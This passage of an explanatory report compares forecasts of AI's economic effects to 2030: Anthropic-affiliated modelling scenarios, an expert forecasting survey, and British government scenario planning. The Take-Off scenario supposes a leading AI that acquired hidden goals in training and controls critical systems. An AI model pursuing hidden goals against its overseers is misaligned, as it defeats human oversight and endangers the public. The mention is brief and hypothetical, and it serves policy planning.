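| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Historical estimates, then assumption |
| Weight of a job search outside one's own group | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Past job changes, then assumption |
| Share of missing workers that growing occupations advertise for each month | 10% | 25% | 50% | Assumption |

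All three scenarios start from the same measurements for mid-2026. Anthropic researchers scored each occupation by the share of its working time spent on tasks for which people already use Claude significantly, with assistance counted as half. The average was 14 percent of all work. Census Bureau surveys found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but these firms use it for only some of their work, so Korinek and colleagues set diffusion at 10 percent. Other counts are much higher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that 56.1 percent of businesses in the payment company Ramp's data were paying for AI in August 2026.

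The gain per task is the fall in cost, measured in logarithms, when AI does the task or helps with it. A gain of 0.45 means the same money buys e^0.45, or 1.57, times as much work. Estimates from conversations with Claude give a gain of 1.6, nearly a fivefold improvement, but the authors start from workplace trials, where gains were about a quarter as large.

About half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, in which a person hands over the whole task. The share is about three quarters when businesses connect Claude to their own software. Earlier research by Acemoglu and Restrepo found that between 1947 and 1987 the American economy created roughly one new task for people for each task automated, but only half as many over the next thirty years.

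These measurements set the scenarios' starting points, but the 2030 values are mostly the authors' choices. Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of work done with AI, which is 1.4 percent in mid-2026 and reaches 4, 12 or 30 percent by 2030, depending on the scenario. The extreme scenario requires a 21-fold increase in three and a half years.

### Why GDP rises more than productivity

The paper's main worked example is the substantial scenario. By Hulten's theorem,

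gain in TFP = labour's share of income × share of work affected × diffusion × gain per task

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

Labour's share comes in because the second term is a share of human work, not of GDP. The full model gives 3.1 percent.

GDP nevertheless rises by 8.3 percent, because the economy also acquires more capital. When machines take over tasks, firms need more of them and bid up the price of renting them. The net return on capital rises from 6.5 to 7 percent, which attracts investment, and by 2030 the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital earns about 42 percent of income on average over the period, so the extra capital adds about 0.42 × 13.8, or 5.8 percent, to output. Higher unemployment lowers output by about half a percent. The three effects add up to 3.1 + 5.8 − 0.5 = 8.4 percent, close to the exact figure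 of 8.3.

The table gives results for the start of 2030. Wages and incomes are percentages above or below their level without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
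| Wages in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | 0 | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | 0 | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario raises TFP by 0.7 percent, close to Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but over fewer years. In the substantial scenario, growth passes the 4.7 percent that the United States reached in 1999, during the dot-com boom. The labour share in that scenario falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so economic data from 2026 can't rule out any of them.

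These figures depend on an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which the paper's sensitivity tests don't vary. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. If the first task becomes unlimited and nothing else changes, the two-task formula gives the same 19 percent rise at an elasticity of 0.2 and a 100 percent rise at 0.5.

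### How automation causes unemployment

AI lowers the number of cognitive workers that firms want at the going wage. Firms no longer need them for automated tasks, and new tasks replace only part of the lost work. Firms may also need fewer workers when AI helps them instead of replacing them. If AI makes a kind of work 10 percent cheaper and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy only about 5 percent more of it, which firms can supply with fewer people. As the economy gets richer, though, demand grows for builders, cooks and care assistants.

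If cognitive wages immediately fell far enough, firms would keep everyone until jobs opened elsewhere. In the model, half of the gap between the actual wage and that lower wage closes each year, so firms lay off the workers they won't employ at the actual wage. Most of these workers must then find jobs in the other group.

The model makes that search less likely to succeed. With a weight of 0.17, a laid-off accountant who looks for work as an electrician is 17 percent as likely to be hired as an otherwise identical person already in that group. The figure comes from job changes between 2010 and 2019. Of unemployed cognitive workers who found jobs, 19 percent moved to the other group, while 11 percent of those from the other group moved into cognitive work. The odds of switching were therefore 19/81 and 11/89. Multiplying these odds cancels the effect of one group hiring more than the other,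 and the square root of the product is 0.17.

Korinek and colleagues lower the weight in the harsher scenarios for two reasons. Only 10 percent of managers and professionals who find work leave the cognitive group, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers, and switching would probably be harder if many people tried it at once. Both reasons are sensible, but no past episode shows how much lower the weight should be. The extreme scenario is milder than the modest scenario in one respect, because growing occupations advertise vacancies five times as fast.

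The figures on Anthropic's web page use rates that match the substantial scenario. About 2.5 percent of all workers are displaced from cognitive jobs by 2030. That includes 1.8 percent who have moved to other occupations and 0.7 percent who still need to. In the extreme scenario, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones.

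How much of the damage takes the form of unemployment depends heavily on how fast wages adjust. The next table shows the extreme scenario at different speeds of wage adjustment.

| Wage gap left after one year | Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers | GDP, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.2% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| 50% (main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
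| 75% | −2.9% | 21.7% | +30.5% |
| 90% | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

Evidence on wages supports very different values. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which points to about 90 percent. But pay for new hires follows productivity closely, and large, lasting shocks can make employers more willing to cut pay. The paper's 50 percent is a compromise, so the 17.9 percent unemployment rate is much less certain than the conclusion that cognitive workers lose.

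### Who receives the gains

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by about 32%. Workers as a group therefore earn about as much as they would have without AI (0.75 × 1.32 ≈ 0.99). Almost all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

Total labour income barely changes because gains in other occupations roughly offset cognitive workers' large losses. Cognitive workers start with about 62 percent of all labour income, and their total pay falls by 31 percent, a loss of about 19 percent of the initial total. The other occupations start with 38 percent. Their wages rise by 33.6 percent and their employment by roughly 13 percent, so their total pay rises by about half, which is also about 19 percent of the initial total.

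A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would replace the income that cognitive workers lose. That is roughly the size of Social Security (US public pensions) and Medicare (US public healthcare for older people) combined. Korinek and colleagues note that the economy gains almost three times what these workers lose, but that no government has paid compensation on this scale for technological change. Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, told NPR that such fast growth would give governments options "unimaginable today". Governments would still have to collect the money from capital owners, whose income accounts for nearly all of the growth.

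The division between wages and profits depends on how easily the economy can add capital. The elasticity of capital supply measures this ease as the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the price of renting capital rises by 1 percent. In the main version of the model, the elasticity is 3.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
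|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 (main version) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

Wages can fall because automation moves the whole payment for a task from workers to capital, however little it saves. If a firm pays $95 for a machine to write a report that it used to pay an employee $100 to write, workers lose $100 of demand for their labour, while the economy saves only $5. Wages still rise if capital is plentiful, because cheap machines make people's remaining work more valuable. But when capital is scarce, its owners can charge more, and their extra income can exceed the saving, in which case wages fall. In the substantial scenario, the paper's approximate formula puts the break-even elasticity at about 1.3.

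In a less favourable version of the substantial scenario, AI replaces workers 90 percent of the time and creates no new tasks, and workers find it as hard to switch jobs as in the extreme scenario. With a capital elasticity of 1, GDP is still 7.2 percent higher, but total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

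An elasticity of 3 looks high for such a short period. The authors chose half of a published long-run value and acknowledge that ordinary saving over five years would supply less capital. They argue that automation mostly needs computing equipment, which firms can build in a year or two and finance from around the world.

The model's own figures suggest that its scenarios require a great deal of new capital. The model values capital at about 3.5 times annual output. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown 2026) puts GDP without AI at $33.6 trillion in 2030, which implies about $117 trillion of capital. The extreme scenario needs 56 percent more capital than that, or about $66 trillion on top of normal investment. This is roughly half of what the United States would produce between mid-2026 and 2030 in that scenario. Even the substantial scenario needs about $16 trillion, or more than $4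 trillion a year, compared with the roughly $760 billion of AI investment that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2026. The results for an elasticity of 1, in which average wages fall, therefore deserve more attention than their place in a robustness check suggests.

The treatment of saving raises a similar doubt. In the extreme scenario, savers earn 8.3 percent while the economy grows by more than 15 percent a year. The model leaves out the link between expected growth and interest rates, which was discussed earlier in relation to GATE. Korinek and colleagues say that adding it could raise the return on capital substantially, and they plan to include it in a later version.

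The model also starts from a labour share of 60 percent, a conventional figure for the United States. Brown reports that workers' share had fallen to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The two figures may differ partly because they are calculated with different treatments of the self-employed or cover different industries. Using the lower figure would reduce the TFP gain in the worked example from 3.2 percent to 2.9 percent.

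### What Americans expect

The authors also asked the public for inputs. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults, weighted to represent the population. Respondents answered five questions about AI and the job market rather than predicting GDP or unemployment, and the authors converted each answer into a value for the model.

| Question about 2030 | Median answer | Value in the model |
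|---|---|---|
| How many of eight tasks will AI do as well as a professional? | Six | 44% of work affected |
| How much of what AI can do will people use it for at work? | 40% | Diffusion of 40% |
| Will AI do the work alone or with a person? | About evenly split | 47% automated |
| How much time does AI save on a suitable task? | About a third | Gain of 0.44 |
| How long will a displaced worker need to find a job in a new occupation? | About 8 months | Search weight of 0.064 |

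The eight tasks range from routine business emails to a scientific discovery worth a Nobel Prize. The model converts the first answer by multiplying the share of tasks by 95 percent, since some cognitive work will stay in person, and by cognitive workers' share of employment. An answer of six tasks gives 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.62, or 0.44. For the last question, respondents were told that a normal job search takes about three months, so an answer of eight months gives 0.17 × 3/8, or 0.064.

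The paper gives a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent and a median unemployment rate of 4.6 percent from this survey, while Anthropic's web page gives 10 percent and around 5 percent. The order of the calculation probably explains the difference in GDP. The paper runs the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030, then takes the median result. Putting the table's five median answers, which may not all have come from any one respondent, into the model's equations instead gives a gain of a little over 10 percent.

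Respondents' answers also vary widely around the median. The middle half imply GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents expect AI to save no time even on suitable tasks. About a tenth give answers consistent with the extreme scenario.

Converting answers about eight tasks into an estimate for all cognitive work is the weakest step. The survey also asked employed people what share of their own working time goes to tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. The median among cognitive workers was 27 percent, but their answers about the eight tasks imply 71 percent. Using 27 percent and keeping the other median answers the same, the model's equations give a GDP gain of only about 4 percent. People may judge their own work more accurately because they know it better, or they may underestimate how replaceable they are.

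### What the model leaves out

**Research.** Faster research adds very little in any of the scenarios. The model gives research a share of GDP, so research grows only because the economy does. In the extreme scenario, this growth raises the stock of ideas by 0.6 percent by 2030. Better ideas in the model don't improve AI or help it automate more tasks, so the feedback behind the takeoff models can't occur. The small effect follows from these assumptions and is not evidence against an explosion. Korinek and colleagues call it a likely lower bound, and several reviewers thought the model underestimated AI's effect on technological progress. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, but the model includes any such improvement only in the assumed gain per task.

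The model excludes rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. The large wage gains outside cognitive work depend on that exclusion. If robots could lay bricks and care for patients, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into, and the people already in those jobs would also compete with machines.

**Demand.** Nolan objects that the model calculates what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can buy it. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argues that the shortage of buyers he and Moll describe could make output shrink. The extreme scenario is less severe than that, because workers' total income stays about the same. But unemployed office workers would spend less, and others might too if they feared for their jobs. Building data centres would raise demand in the meantime, and several reviewers asked the authors to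 state clearly that the model also leaves this out.

**Financial crashes and catastrophe.** Gizmodo's *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030* points out that the model has no AI bubble that could burst and no outcome in which AI kills everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. The authors acknowledge that they left out financial disruption and catastrophic risk, so even the extreme scenario describes a world in which AI remains under control.

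The model assumes that everyone in a group earns the same wage and that a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full pay. In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their earnings, and those who change occupation lose the most. The model therefore understates the earnings lost by switching, and reviewers said it gives only a coarse picture of how displacement affects people.

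Outside economists including Acemoglu, Moll and Restrepo commented on an early draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Reviewers noted that AI might raise the return on capital and that wages in the two groups might diverge, so the published version includes both effects. Other disputes remain open. Some reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

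Some also doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink. In the model they always do, because an elasticity below 1 means that lower prices don't increase demand enough to prevent it. If cheaper legal advice led people to buy much more of it, and lawyers still had to do part of the work, law firms could hire more lawyers even as AI took over much of their current work.

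## What economists predict under each scenario

Korinek and colleagues chose the inputs to their scenarios and used a model to calculate the economic results. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and 13 co-authors instead described scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030 and asked people to predict the economic results. Respondents also estimated how likely each scenario was, which makes it possible to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics.

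### Who took part

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists, of whom 121 are in the final sample. They found economists through conferences, leading economics departments, and publications on AI, growth and technology. They also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of them are among the 69 economists in the sample. Participants were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this.

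Of the 52 AI specialists, 27 work at AI companies and 25 are policy researchers at think tanks and similar organisations. The survey also includes 401 members of the American public and 38 "superforecasters", people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey. Prizes went to those who explained their forecasts best, since nobody can check the forecasts for years.

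For each outcome, respondents gave an overall forecast and one for each of three scenarios. For some outcomes, they also gave a range, with a 10 percent chance that the result would fall below it and a 10 percent chance that it would fall above it.

### Three levels of AI in 2030

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
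| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research done in months or days |
| Writing and business | Adding items to an online grocery order | High-quality novels and complex business roles | Prize-winning books and the work of a competent chief executive |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people; taxis drive anywhere people can | Help in any home or factory |

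AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't specify how many firms use AI, so respondents had to judge how quickly it would spread. They gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best overall match for AI at the end of 2030. The averages were as follows.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
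|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI specialists | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

People within each group differ much more than the groups differ from one another. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more.

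### The forecasts

The next table shows the economists' median forecasts, with the median low and high figures in brackets where the survey asked for them. Growth rates are averages over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The other figures are for 2030 and 2050.

| | Recent value | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) |
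| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| TFP growth, 2025–2029 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| TFP growth, 2045–2049 | | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% (57.3 to 65.0) | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% (54.7 to 62.3) |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 | | 58.3% (50.0 to 65.0) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (45.5 to 61.0) |
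| Wealth owned by the richest tenth, 2030 | 71.2% | 73.2% (69.0 to 78.0) | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% (69.8 to 80.4) |
| Wealth owned by the richest tenth, 2050 | | 75.0% (69.0 to 80.2) | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% (69.9 to 85.2) |

An overall forecast of steady 2.5 percent growth is about a percentage point a year above the two official long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison, which put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. For that later period, it would therefore be misleading to read the 2.5 percent forecast as a prediction that AI will change little.

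Under rapid progress, the economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent, so most people who stop working leave the labour force instead of looking for another job. The paper attributes about 10 million lost jobs to AI by 2050, based on the gap in labour force participation between the rapid and slow scenarios. From its early 2026 level of 62 percent, participation falls by 7 percentage points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one. The difference of 4.2 points, applied to about 270 million people aged 16 and over, is roughly 11 million. "Lost jobs" is a loose description because the figure would include people who chose to stop working, such as those who retired early on gains from shares in AI companies.

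With rapid progress, output in 2050 would be 25 percent higher than in the overall forecast, but the median household's income would be only 7 percent higher, at $100,000 instead of about $93,000. Labour's share of income would fall from 55 percent to 45 percent.

The groups give similar forecasts for the rapid scenario up to 2030 but differ more about the late 2040s.

| Group | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | Wealth owned by the richest tenth, 2050 |
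|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) | 55% | 80% |
| AI specialists | 3.7% (2.2 to 6.5) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 3.5% (2.0 to 6.0) | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) | 58% | 80% |

The widely quoted growth figure of around 4 percent a year is for the late 2040s and combines the forecasts of economists and AI specialists. The medians for 2025–2029 support klementoninvesting's claim, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, that nobody outside the AI industry expects more than 4 percent a year even with rapid progress. But the public's median for the 2040s is higher, and a quarter of the economists expect at least 4.5 percent in both periods. A quarter of the AI specialists expect 10 percent or more in the 2040s.

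Chivers (2026) reported in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that growth could reach levels not seen since World War II. The economists' median forecast is lower. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that the last ten-year period in which American growth exceeded 3.5 percent was 1992 to 2001.

### Why rapid progress adds so little

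The economists' most common explanation was that firms take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity, cars and personal computers. Many also said that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Some expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset part of the gain. Several doubted that any rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent, because none ever has. A few lowered their forecasts because rapid progress might lead to war, social collapse or loss of control over AI.

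People leaving the labour force would also reduce growth. If participation fell from 62.6 to 59.3 percent over five years and the adult population stayed the same, the number of workers would fall by about 1.1 percent a year. With a labour share of 60 percent, this would take about 0.6 percentage points off annual growth.

The forecasts up to 2030 are also low because they are averages over five years, while the scenario describes AI at the end of that period. If the economy grew by 2 percent in each of the first four years and by 10 percent in the fifth, the average would be only 3.6 percent. A respondent could therefore expect explosive growth to begin in 2029 and still give a figure below 4 percent.

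Over the same five years, growth averages about 3.6 percent in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario and about 8 percent in their extreme one. The economists' 3.3 percent is closer to the substantial scenario, even though AI in the rapid scenario is more capable than in either, since Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics. Slow adoption may not fully explain the gap, because the economists expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 if progress is rapid, close to the 30 percent of work that people do with AI in the extreme scenario. The two measures differ, since an hour counts as assisted even if AI saves only a few minutes of it, but the comparison suggests that the economists also expect AI to save less on the work it does.

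The forecasts for the 2040s are harder to defend. By then, firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt machines that surpass people at most mental and physical work, and those machines could help build the missing power stations and factories. Growth of 3.5 percent is still possible if people still have to do a few essential tasks or if governments restrict AI. But even Moll and Imas use a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, without assuming anything like the rapid scenario.

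### From scenarios to an overall forecast

An overall forecast should equal the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario. For the economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, this gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 0.77 + 1.23 + 0.46 = 2.5 percent.

This matches the overall forecast that the economists gave directly. The match is only rough evidence that their forecasts are consistent, because the calculation combines average probabilities with median growth rates, and medians don't generally add up this way.

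Under the same formula, the probability of rapid progress has little effect on expected growth. If that probability rose from 14 to 50 percent, with the other scenarios' probabilities reduced proportionally, expected growth would be only 2.8 percent. If it stayed at 14 percent but growth under rapid progress were 10 percent, expected growth would be 3.4 percent.

A partial check on this comes from February 2026, when researchers put a shorter version of the questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group of experts who answer monthly surveys. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent probability, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, but the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5 percent in both surveys.

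### What the respondents disagree about

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance, or spread, of economists' forecasts into three parts: each economist's own uncertainty, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and disagreement about which level is likely.

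| Outcome | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement about economic effects | Disagreement about AI's capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 | 80.8% | 19.0% | 0.1% |

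About 98 percent of the disagreement over growth up to 2030 is therefore about economic effects. The calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about economics. This makes little difference, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are 0.6 percentage points apart.

The results for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the next twenty years open. Two economists can agree that progress will be rapid until 2030, while one expects it to stop there and the other expects machines to do all work by 2040. Their forecasts for 2050 would then differ because they disagree about AI, but the calculation counts the difference as disagreement about economics. This may help explain why disagreement about effects is so large for participation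 in 2050.

The result also depends on who answered. Few respondents expect both rapid progress and explosive growth, so whether progress is rapid makes little difference to most of their forecasts. In the paper's invented example, two forecasters give rapid progress a 40 and a 10 percent chance. They expect growth of 8 and 6 percent if it happens and about 2 percent otherwise, and differences between the scenarios account for 89 percent of the variance. Cunningham's claim could therefore be right about the public debate, which includes people at AI companies with much more extreme views than most of this sample.

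Policy preferences differed far more than forecasts. Of the six policies in the survey, economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour force participation the most, but only 14 percent of them supported it, compared with 57 percent of the public. Seventy-two percent of economists supported retraining for displaced workers, although they expected it to add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth even with rapid progress.

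### How much the forecasts are worth

Only about 2.5 percent of the invited experts are in the final sample, and people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI may not share their colleagues' views. Weighting by experience and region can't correct for that. The samples are also small. For growth in the 2040s under rapid progress, the 95 percent confidence interval for the median is 3.0 to 4.0 percent among economists and 3.5 to 7.0 percent among AI specialists. These intervals overlap, so the difference between the two groups is less certain than it appears from the medians alone.

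The survey showed past values of each outcome prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have kept the forecasts too close to history. History is a sensible starting point for an overall forecast, but it is less helpful for the rapid scenario because no past economy had machines that surpassed people at most tasks. The researchers could measure the effect in a future survey by hiding the historical data from half of the respondents.

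Respondents' past accuracy gives only limited reason to trust their forecasts. The superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, and the researchers chose the economists for their publications and positions, not for their record in forecasting AI. Economists' assumptions about AI have sometimes gone out of date quickly, including Acemoglu's about which tasks firms could profitably automate. A poor record on AI's abilities would be a reason to adjust the scenario probabilities, but it wouldn't show that the conditional forecasts were wrong, and those matter more to the result.

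AI's small effect on productivity so far fits the economists' view that adoption takes time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, an analysis mostly completed in June 2026, Federal Reserve staff find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all and that its effects on jobs also appear small (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). This evidence covers the AI of 2025 and early 2026, which was much less capable than the AI in the rapid scenario.

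Progress in AI since the survey is difficult to compare with the scenarios, which require AI to do tasks as cheaply and reliably as a person. A system that solved a famous research problem at enormous cost, or succeeded once in twenty attempts, wouldn't qualify. Abilities will also arrive at different times. An AI that could complete half of the software tasks that take a person a day would roughly meet the slow scenario's standard for software. If the length of task AI could complete kept doubling every four to seven months, as METR's measurements suggest, it would complete half of five-day tasks within 9 to 16 months. Robots may improve much more slowly. By 2030, AI might match the rapid scenario in software and the slow one in housework, and the survey had no separate question about economic growth in that case.

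## Scenario exercises by governments, central banks and workshops

Karger and colleagues' three scenarios differ only in what AI can do. A government planning for 2030 also needs to consider who will control the most advanced systems, how widely people will use them and whether countries will cooperate on safety. No economic model covers all of this, so planners usually write qualitative scenarios. They list the factors that are both important and hard to predict (the "critical uncertainties"), combine them into a few coherent futures, and ask how a policy would work in each. Planners in other fields have done this for decades. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, drew on Shell's energy scenarios and the pathways used in climate research when it designed its AI scenarios.

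### Five futures for Britain

The British Government Office for Science drew up its first AI scenarios in 2023 and replaced them three years later. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the 2023 team chose five critical uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. They did not vote on likelihood, so the five are not necessarily equally probable.

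For the 2026 version, the team rewrote the scenarios and separated job losses from adoption, since firms can use AI widely without dismissing people. This brought the number of uncertainties to six, each scored from 1 to 5. A low distribution score means a few companies and countries monopolise advanced AI, and a high displacement score means AI mainly replaces workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
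|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code but struggles with long, open-ended work. Investors lose confidence in 2028, and AI adds very little to growth. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but anyone can download and adapt systems almost as good as the best. More firms and more criminals use them.

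Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also start from the same technology, which can do most of what a person working remotely does. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, unemployment is stable, and British growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and the resulting fall in spending cancels almost all the growth AI would have brought.

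In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading AI acquired hidden goals during training and controls critical systems, while governments in an arms race dismiss the warnings. Unemployment is above recession levels, yet growth matches that of the post-war boom, which in Britain was roughly 3 percent a year. That is modest for AI that compresses decades of science into years. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has American growth of 15 percent, even without rapid progress in robotics. Growth in Take-Off may be lower partly because its AI has had only a year or two to spread.

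The difference in growth between Transformation Economy and Take-Off is harder to explain. Mass unemployment reduces spending in both. In Take-Off, luxury spending and an investment boom make up for it, but in Transformation Economy they don't, partly because profits go abroad. But American organisations control the leading AI in both scenarios, so profits could leave Britain in either. Both outcomes are possible, but the scenarios have no equations, so a reader can't check how much luxury spending or investment would turn one into the other. The Government Office for Science says other government teams are working on more detailed models of AI's effect on productivity and growth.

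The five scenarios also omit some possible futures. Every scenario rated 3 or more for capability is rated 4 or 5 for adoption, although the Government Office for Science acknowledges that adoption of very capable AI could be low for legal, cultural or organisational reasons. Slow adoption was also the economists' most common explanation for their modest forecasts under rapid progress, so the scenarios leave out the future many of them had in mind. They also include no future in which AI surpasses experts and stays under control. A department that used only these scenarios might assume that the most capable AI must also be the most dangerous.

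### Testing a policy against each future

The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do about AI, so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, they try out a policy in every scenario. In the third exercise, they introduce a shock, such as the discovery that safety checks agreed with the leading laboratories don't work.

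Suppose a government plans to retrain displaced office workers and pay for the courses from income tax. In Slow Burn, few people need the courses. In Open Frontier, most displaced workers find new jobs but often at much lower pay, so training could help them earn more. In Transformation Economy, the new jobs require physical presence, manual skill or human contact, so a course in data analysis would be of little use. Income tax revenue would also fall just as more people needed help. Comparing the plan across the three scenarios suggests including courses for physical and face-to-face work, and finding funding that doesn't depend on wages.

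A government can also prepare different measures for different levels of unemployment. The Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, a newsletter from a nonprofit concerned with AI's economic effects, describes such a proposal by Anthropic. The proposal would introduce wage insurance and capital accounts now, and expand unemployment insurance if unemployment reached recession levels. It would add new taxes and payments resembling a universal basic income only if unemployment rose to unprecedented levels.

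Total unemployment is probably a better trigger than the number of jobs employers say they have cut because of AI. Employers may have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that employers attributed about 40 percent of layoffs in May 2026 to AI, compared with 4.5 percent across 2025. Payrolls still grew that month, and the economist Jason Furman judged AI's overall effect on employment "small to zero".

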